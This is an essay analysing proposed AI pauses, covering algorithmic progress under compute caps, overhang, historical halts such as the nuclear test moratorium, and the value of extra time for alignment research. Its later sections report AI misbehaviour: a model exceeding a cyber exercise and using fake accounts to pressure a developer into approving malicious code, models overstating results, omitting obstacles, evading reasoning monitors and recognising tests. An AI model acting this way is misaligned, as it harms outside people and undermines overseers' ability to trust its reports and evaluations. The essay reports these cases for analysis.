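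He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the smaller model, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. A correction of this size lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, whereas Forethought's earlier calculation roughly halves it. Companies could settle the question by publishing the constant-compute measurement, as Davidson asks them to.

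The sixfold estimate lies somewhere in between. Ho and colleagues compare models from several years in which compute grew quickly. They had too little data to test whether methods save the same share of compute at every scale, so they assume that they do.

#### Can small experiments find new methods?

A cap would also slow progress if researchers could not discover or confirm new methods without very large experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that help mainly at high compute from those that help at any scale. Josephson, a co-author, summarised the findings for Epoch AI's newsletter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), and concluded that the methods that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first developed the three largest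 advances on the article's list at tiny scale.

The two advances that Gundlach and colleagues found most important mostly support the commenter. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was already visible in models far smaller than any cap would cover. Chinchilla scaling is a better example of a method whose advantage doesn't show in small experiments. It corrected a rule that Kaplan himself had published with colleagues in 2020, based partly on models that were too small. According to Forethought, the two rules perform about equally at 10^20 operations, and the newer one does better only in larger runs. But 10^20 is still a ten-thousandth of the treaty's limit, and a cap at the size of today's largest runs would leave room for far bigger experiments, so neither kind of cap would have prevented these discoveries.

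The transformer looks obvious partly because we already know it works, and the next important method could be harder to find using small models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and that nobody would find these if the cap on training were too low. A new method also has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning, and a small advantage at small scale is easy to miss.

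#### What the studies leave out

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cover only methods up to 2023 and only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone might push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks.

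It is unclear how much reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought expects it to depend considerably on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and small models tend to stop improving early. But under a cap at today's frontier, developers could still apply better reinforcement learning to models that are already large enough to benefit from it.

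A twofold gain a year therefore looks like a cautious estimate for a pause that stops only larger training runs, and sixfold is still possible. Within a year, even the lower rate would let a training run at the cap achieve nearly twice as much.

### Would researchers still have the compute they need?

Experiments need compute too, even when each is small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. The recent rate of algorithmic progress may therefore depend on rapidly growing research budgets, regardless of the size of the largest training run.

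Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula by Ryan Greenblatt for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions, but they show how differently two kinds of pause would work. At the developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, final training runs use about 10 to 23 percent of research compute. If a narrow cap stopped those runs and a company moved all the chips they used to experiments, the experiments would have 11 to 29 percent more compute, and methods would improve 5 to 12 percent faster. If the company's research compute also tripled over a year, progress would become 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

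A limit on all research compute would have the opposite effect. If governments cut research compute by 90 percent and the number of researchers stayed the same, methods would improve at about 35 percent of the earlier rate. Tadepalli favours restrictions of this kind. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work such a limit should cover.

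### What if AI systems search for the methods?

Under the same formula, progress also speeds up if AI systems add to the supply of research labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

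An outside assessment also found a large effect. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research compute. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

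*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

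Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested models on a harder problem, inventing a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

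AI systems can now be very good at choosing experiments for a question someone has already posed, and still be poor at inventing a new training method. Even the first ability could weaken any limit on research compute during a pause, because a company whose AI systems get more than twice as much out of each experiment can learn as much with half the chips. The second test is also a poor guide to a long pause, since it measured models that developers have already surpassed.

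A cap on training runs does not stop any of this work. Existing models can run experiments below the cap. If they find a better method, the company can train a more capable model within the cap and use that model to look for the next improvement.

#### Could progress accelerate under a cap?

This cycle might speed up or slow down. In Davidson's account, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. If r is above one, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. The more efficient AI researchers then do more than twice as much research, and progress accelerates into a software-driven intelligence explosion. If r is below one, the AI researchers improve too slowly to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and progress slows.

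The dispute about scale dependence therefore affects whether an intelligence explosion could happen during a pause, as well as how fast progress would be. Suppose that past data give an r of 1.5 (an invented figure). If correcting for scale lowers r by a quarter, as in Davidson's example, it stays above one, and an intelligence explosion could happen under a cap on training runs. If the correction halves r to 0.75, the cycle gradually slows unless compute or other inputs keep growing. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say which correction is right, so a government that relied on a cap alone would be taking the risk that the smaller one is.

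### What happens to the methods when the pause ends?

Some plans allow research to continue but restrict what companies may do with the results. Under the AI 2040 plan, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once, which would add to the speed-up from accumulated chips. Published methods are available to everyone and, unlike chips, don't have to be bought and installed.

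The two overhangs multiply. If the stock of AI compute triples and methods improve sixfold each year, a developer that resumes after two years can use 9 × 36 = 324 times as much effective compute as when the pause began. If methods only double every 13 months, the figure is about 32. As with chips alone, developers would at most catch up to where they would have been without the pause.

Several things would delay or shrink the jump. Many methods help only when a company trains a new model with them, which takes time. Gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that their improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving, not the predicted 21.7-fold. If separately tested methods overlapped as much after a two-year pause, an apparent gain of 36-fold would be about 11-fold. Engineers would also need to make the combined methods work in a large training run, which nobody would have been allowed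 to try during the pause.

But scale dependence could also make the jump larger than expected. A method that saves little compute in a run below the cap may save far more in a run a hundred times as large, so experiments during the pause would understate its value. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold in the smallest comparisons to an estimated 352-fold at 10^22 operations. If most new methods are like this, a cap slows progress more while it lasts but leads to a larger jump when developers enlarge their runs again.

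Forethought doubts that governments can hold back AI methods while letting training runs grow, as the AI 2040 plan intends. The plan would enlarge runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035, and each increase in compute could make undiscovered methods hard to overlook. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers working at today's scale could hardly miss it, since even a badly built one would far outperform an LSTM.

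## Does progress return to its old trend when a halt ends?

Spare chips and unused methods determine how far developers could advance after a pause, but not how far they would actually get or how quickly. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it.

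### Two simple models of resumption

Stein-Perlman describes two extreme scenarios. In one, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump back to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, developers resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a 12-month pause delays every later AI model by 12 months.

The table applies both models to a 12-month pause and adds an invented case between them, in which developers recover half of the delay during the first six months. It measures capability in months of progress at the old rate, counted from the start of the pause.

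| Months since the pause began | No pause | Leap to the old trend | Resume at the old rate | Win back half in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 24 | 30 |

If developers win back a share c of a pause of T months, and take m months to do it, they advance during those months at

1 + cT/m

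times the old rate. In the intermediate case that is 1 + 6/6, or twice the old rate. Complete catch-up spread over three years would be only a third faster than normal. Winning back half of the delay in a single month would be seven times as fast as normal, and probably much worse for safety researchers, even though the pause would have delayed later models by six months. The speed of the catch-up therefore matters at least as much as its size.

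Stein-Perlman thinks the answer lies between the two models but doesn't know where. One reason is that developers learn things from each increase in scale that help them with the next. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better, he writes, if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A developer that went straight from 10^26 to 10^28 would skip that step.

He also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If methods improve threefold a year, five years without those improvements would have made that run about as effective as a 2023 run with 1/243 of the compute.

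The other reason is that AI progress leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so the trend that developers are supposed to return to would itself be delayed. Stein-Perlman notes that frightening new capabilities might instead lead the public or governments to hold AI back, but he expects the feedback to favour progress overall.

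How much feedback a pause interrupts depends on what it stops. Under a cap on training runs, companies would lose only the revenue and research help that better models would have added. That loss would have been small in 2023, when AI contributed little to AI research, and would be larger now that AI systems do much more of it. But the same systems could help a company learn what it had missed faster once the pause ended.

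### Have other technologies surged after a halt?

Stein-Perlman thought good historical analogies would be useful evidence but doubted that any existed. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and answered "No" in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023).

Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a regulation, had stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving. A case counted as overhang only if the better input then drove rapid growth back to the earlier trend. He searched a database of 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time, and 21 case studies AI Impacts had compiled on sudden technological progress. Altogether he looked at several hundred graphs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

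The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to military production, and apart from a new record in 1947, it did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the trend of the 1920s and 1930s before progress stalled again.

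Heninger points out that few people put much money into fast cars, and that in a more important field someone might have used a jet engine sooner, which would have made progress smoother. For AI, money seems to have the opposite effect, because rich companies can't use it to smooth out progress while the law forbids it, but can use it to move very quickly when the law changes.

The graph of optical cable capacity looked most like overhang, with a stall followed by a rapid return to trend. Heninger excluded it because the stall had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three separate changes before it would work. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up with the next.

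Heninger's examples of bans are weaker evidence. Manufacturing generally improved during Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when the ban ended, but Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices collapsed, though drinking habits and taxes also affect consumption. Heninger also notes that supporters of nuclear power expect looser safety rules to make reactors about ten times cheaper, whereas the 1960s trend would imply a million times cheaper. However, that trend rests on only four years of data, and the rules are still in place, so the example is evidence only of what people expect.

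Readers later pointed Heninger to the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington Naval Conference had largely stopped the building of new battleships, and the United States then built a huge fleet during the Second World War. The available figures on total tonnage seem to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Heninger decided he could not trust these figures, because they mix warships with support vessels and are wrong by a factor of about ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how much a country wants to spend on it. The American fleet would have grown enormously after 1941 with or without an earlier treaty.

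Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. A ban also dispels the hype that brings money and talent into a new field. Investors may return quickly, but people who have chosen other careers may not. Finally, a pause reduces demand for the input, though this could not have affected the land speed record because record-breaking cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

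Bans tend to be extended, which explains why examples are rare but not what happens when a ban does end. Heninger does not say how many of his several hundred graphs contained a halt that outsiders had imposed and later lifted completely. If there were only a handful, the absence of surges among them is weak evidence. He thought overhang was still plausible for AI, but that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

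#### The objection that AI depends on compute

A reader's comment on the study, on the AI Impacts blog, gives the main reason to think AI might be different. In many fields the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so a halt stops that research and nothing accumulates. In AI the bottleneck might instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this objection matters. Suppose a pause stops both training and research for a year while the stock of chips triples. Tripling compute adds 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18 points, on their scale, and the frontier normally advances by 0.55 points a year. Developers could therefore recover about four of the twelve lost months once they had trained a model on all their chips. The other eight months of progress depend on methods that nobody would have been working on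 during the pause.

If methods also kept improving, as they would under a cap on training runs alone, developers could make up more of the delay. In principle, they could make up all of it except what they would have learned from the runs they skipped. So the objection is strongest against a pause that only caps training runs, which is the easiest kind to enforce, and Heninger's analogies best fit a pause that also stops research.

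### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, and some feared they might create dangerous new microbes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop such experiments until they had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that research should resume under strict safety rules.

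The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, issued detailed rules in June 1976. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts, none passed. The NIH began to relax its rules in January 1979, after experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) describes further relaxations in 1980. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with the laboratory strain that scientists used in about 80 percent of studies.

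Heninger cites this case as a ban that left stricter rules behind. It did, but within seven years of Berg's letter most of the research was free of them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes molecular biologists and the first biotechnology companies racing to clone genes by the early 1980s, so a short halt that everyone observes evidently need not destroy enthusiasm for a promising technology. This counts against Heninger's argument about hype.

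The case can't show whether progress returned to its old trend, because the field was too new to have much of one. Berg published his splicing technique in 1972, and other scientists carried out the first cloning experiment in 1973. The National Library of Medicine judges that the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" but does not measure the pace before or after. Biologists also had no equivalent of a growing stock of chips to use once the moratorium ended. The rules then loosened over several years, so even a large backlog of experiments might not have produced a visible jump.

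### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Research on dangerous viruses recovered much more slowly. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Scientists call this gain-of-function research, a term that also covers much harmless work. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Influenza researchers had already tried a shorter halt of their own in 2012, which they planned for 60 days but ended after a year.

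The funding pause affected a small field. The Congressional Research Service counted letters to at least 14 institutions, which together had 18 grants or contracts. Some of the work turned out to be low-risk. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose work on bird flu had helped to start the controversy, planned to propose experiments that his team could not do during the pause.

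The riskiest work did not surge after the pause. A committee in the US health department now had to review such projects before they could be funded. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the department's official record, lists only four projects. The committee approved two that the pause had interrupted, which were funded in 2019, more than a year after the pause formally ended. It rejected the dangerous parts of the other two.

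Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a team that applied in February 2022 for funding to study mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The virologist Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her laboratory in 2015. She and others told Undark that their field had become more cautious.

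Here the new rules, more than scientists' abilities, seem to have determined the pace of research. A licensing system that replaced an AI pause could have the same effect. But the Covid-19 pandemic also made this research far more controversial, so the pause doesn't explain all of the caution after 2020. The evidence also concerns American funding, and researchers with American affiliations contributed to only about half of the publications on this and closely related work that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified between 2000 and mid-2022.

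Money is the biggest difference between this case and AI. These virologists depended on government grants and had no product to sell, so a slow committee was enough to stop them. AI companies have their own money, and investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips would press the companies and the government to resume quickly.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–1961

Nuclear testing is the clearest example of a surge after a halt. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed later that month. The Arms Control Association gives the number of tests in each year.

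| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out 136 nuclear tests from 1959 through 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last 16 months, so by this measure it made up for the whole moratorium. The United States did not, carrying out 106 tests compared with 308 at its 1958 rate. But 1958 is probably too high a baseline, because both countries had reason to hurry before the approaching halt. At their 1957 rates, the Soviet Union would have carried out 64 tests in the four years and the United States 128. By that measure, the Soviet Union carried out more than twice as many tests as expected, and the United States about five sixths as many.

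One reason for the difference was preparation. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address to the nation, President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret for many months. He argued that the United States could not have done the same because good scientists won't keep working on an experiment that may never happen. He was justifying his decision to resume atmospheric tests, so he had an interest in making the moratorium look one-sided. But Time's *The Atom* reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 that scientists were anxious to test fully.

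The number of tests measures activity, but it is harder to tell how much the weapons improved. Kennedy said more than half of the Soviet tests in autumn 1961 were to develop new weapons. Fourteen yielded about a megaton or more, nearly half of all the tests of that size the country had ever conducted. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe studied the results and, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, found that Soviet scientists had greatly increased the explosive power they could get from a given weight and had overtaken the United States in some areas. Kennedy nevertheless said that the tests alone had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority.

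American experts had expected something like this. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* contains the advice a group of scientists gave Kennedy in July 1961, weeks before the moratorium collapsed. They thought that if both countries resumed testing, both would probably reach about the same level of warhead technology fairly soon. They saw little chance that large warheads would improve in ways they had not already predicted, and they did not consider any American test so urgent that a reasonable further delay would be critical.

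The surge was also short. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space (National Security Archive, 2003). Testing continued underground, but the yearly total never again came close to that of 1962.

Of the three halts, this one most resembles a cap on large training runs, because designers kept working and only the decisive experiment was off limits. It shows that a determined developer can make up for almost three years of missed experiments in little more than one. It can't show how quickly AI capabilities would rise, because a better bomb does not help design the next one, and warheads were approaching limits that experts could largely foresee. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. Kennedy's point about idle laboratories is also less reassuring for AI, because under a cap on training runs companies would not have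 to keep their staff on standby. Their engineers would be training smaller models and running large clusters of chips every day. The companies would be about as ready to resume as the Soviet Union was in 1961, without having to prepare in secret.

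## Does extra time make alignment research more likely to succeed?

Safety researchers keep what they learn during a pause, however fast developers catch up afterward. How much that knowledge is worth depends on safety productivity, the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard. Even a short pause can lower the total risk if safety productivity is high, but a long pause achieves little through research if safety productivity is close to zero.

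Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the basic case for more time in an essay on restraining AI development. He argues that at each stage, developers have to make sure the next AI they build won't destroy humanity. Safety progress takes time, so they will fail if they have too little time.

### Work that more researchers can't speed up

People can share some research tasks but not others. A large team can test a hundred training methods at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the team has to run them in order. Suppose that learning to build advanced AI safely takes S months of work that must happen in sequence, plus W researcher-months of work that people can divide among themselves. With N researchers, the whole programme takes

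S + W/N

months. As an invented example, let S be 24 and W be 12,000. Then 500 researchers need 48 months, 1,000 need 36 and 5,000 need a little over 26, but no number of researchers can finish in less than 24. If dangerous AI would arrive in 18 months, hiring alone can't solve the problem. A 12-month pause with no catch-up afterwards moves the deadline to 30 months, and 2,000 researchers can then finish in time.

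Nobody knows how large S is. The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that people can't do in parallel. Anthropic's alignment science blog describes the goal as knowing enough to be confident that a model is aligned when an alignment process appears to succeed. It says that solving this problem definitively "could easily take many years". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project's Lifland (2026) also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research.

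Amodei hopes that just a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risks. He wrote in his November essay that the right choices can make them "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Part of the disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. Two years could then remove much of the risk and still leave some that would take decades to remove. But if alignment depends on a long series of ideas that don't help much until all of them are in place, a two-year pause would achieve very little.

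AI systems that do research could shorten only part of S. They can read, reason and write code much faster than people, but a training run takes just as long when an AI starts it. If half of the 24 months in the example is thinking and AI does that part ten times as fast, S falls to about 13 months. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and puts much of his hope in automating their work, but he says it still matters how much time the AI researchers have.

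People also have to check the research that AIs produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This bottleneck probably slows safety research more than capability research, because a benchmark can often show whether a model has become more capable, but a person has to judge whether an argument that it is safe holds up.

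### Would a pause free people and chips for safety?

A pause could also increase the amount of safety research done each month. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a pause stopped capability research and Anthropic moved a tenth of its other research and development compute to safety, safety researchers would have about 2.6 times as much compute. With the same staff, their work would go about 50 percent faster if safety research responds to compute as software progress does in Greenblatt's formula, though nobody has shown that it does.

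Companies would be more likely to move chips and staff to alignment research under a ban on capability research than under a cap on training runs alone, because the ban would leave them with fewer other uses for both.

Anthropic is now trying something similar on a small scale by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims are to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the internal values someone would need to steal to copy the model). Amodei says the delay is a precaution, not a response to an incident. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, while smaller research projects continued.

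A hundred people working for six weeks do as much work as one person working for more than 11 years. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research is continuing. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. In the formula above, Anthropic has increased N but gained almost no time for work that must be done in sequence.

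Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland predicts that keeping this promise throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

It isn't clear how much the six-week delay slows Anthropic. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a pretence. Either way, outsiders can't tell how much safer the delay will make the next model.

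### Can today's models teach the right lessons?

Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, try to correct it and see whether the correction works. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited them to models that Belrose thought were already well aligned. She distinguished alignment from resistance to manipulation by users, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned.

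Belrose used the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a test case. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. According to Belrose, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading group of theorists, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She said most people in the field came to see Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", in which an AI has to work out what a person wants, as mostly irrelevant to modern systems. Belrose expected that a pause would bring back these conditions and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodox because nobody could test them.

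One important weakness of the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no powerful general models, whereas during a pause they would keep the best models in existence. Some early experiments also proved useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, is one success Belrose herself cites. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games.

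Amodei agrees with Belrose about the models of 2023 but calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One example comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of Claude Mythos 5, an exercise that involved stealing protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code.

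Researchers limited to GPT-4 probably could not have studied this kind of behaviour, so Belrose's argument was quite strong against the pause she was criticising. It is weaker against a pause at the 2026 frontier, though it still applies to any failure that appears only in more capable models. That is one reason Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants companies that can't get a global pause to save their delay until just before superintelligence.

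Belrose also predicted that a pause would bring safety research under government control, with each project needing approval from officials checking that it wouldn't advance capabilities. She expected this to slow the research substantially, as drug regulation slows medicine. Carlsmith wants the rules for a pause to guarantee from the start that alignment researchers have enough compute and access to suitably capable AI systems. This would help only if officials could tell safety research from capability research, which is sometimes very difficult.

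### Does safety knowledge carry over to stronger models?

Alignment research on today's models reduces later risk only to the extent that it still applies to their successors. If 90 percent of the knowledge remains useful after each new generation of models, 59 percent is still useful after five generations, compared with 3 percent if only half remains useful each time. The knowledge doesn't go out of date during a pause, because no new generation arrives. But if developers jump several model sizes at once when the pause ends, they may lose as much of it in one step as they would otherwise have lost in several.

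Anthropic already relies on experience with earlier models to judge the safety of newer ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice, partly because of this experience. The limitations it lists include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. A sudden change would make experience with earlier models a poor guide, and a model that recognises tests could hide the change.

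General methods probably transfer to new models better than facts about particular models do. Developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback on each new model, but a list of questions that one model answers dishonestly may be useless a year later. But even a general method can stop working. Human feedback relies on people recognising good answers, which becomes harder as the work gets more difficult to check. This would be a serious problem for a pause, because the research would seem to be going well until it was applied to the models for which it mattered most.

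### What if safety research makes models more capable?

Much safety research has also made AI more useful. Belrose's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. She concluded that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable" and that alignment research might not flourish while capability research was on hold. Supporters of a pause might instead worry that safety research allowed during the pause would bring dangerous AI closer.

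The overlap between safety and capabilities research also weakens the case for a pause because companies already have a reason to develop safety techniques that improve their products. The extra time adds more in areas with less commercial value, such as finding out whether a model conceals its goals or whether a safety test can be trusted. But any capability gains from safety research do less harm while developers can't use them in larger training runs, although they add to the algorithmic overhang.

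Some supporters of a long pause would not use it for alignment research on AI. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment later. He expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Computer simulations of human brains could think faster, but Carlsmith thinks scientists are still far from making any they could trust. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on such simulations.

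Carlsmith also doubts that governments could maintain a pause for decades, mainly because algorithmic research is hard to police. For a pause of a few years, he thinks it is more promising to develop AI systems that can do alignment research safely. Some of that research will also improve capabilities, so his plan works only if people can keep control of these systems and prevent dangerous uses of their discoveries.

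### What changed between recent models?

If safety research is productive, new models should be safer than earlier ones, at least at tasks that both can do. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions.

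The tests may also have become less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the models). According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere, so some of the improvement in the workplace tasks may not be real. Equal scores on the other tests are ambiguous for the same reason.

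The assessments of Claude Mythos 5 raise a similar problem. Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better. But XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Better training would be good evidence that researchers can learn from one model and correct the next, but if greater awareness explains the improvement, researchers have learned much less than the results suggest.

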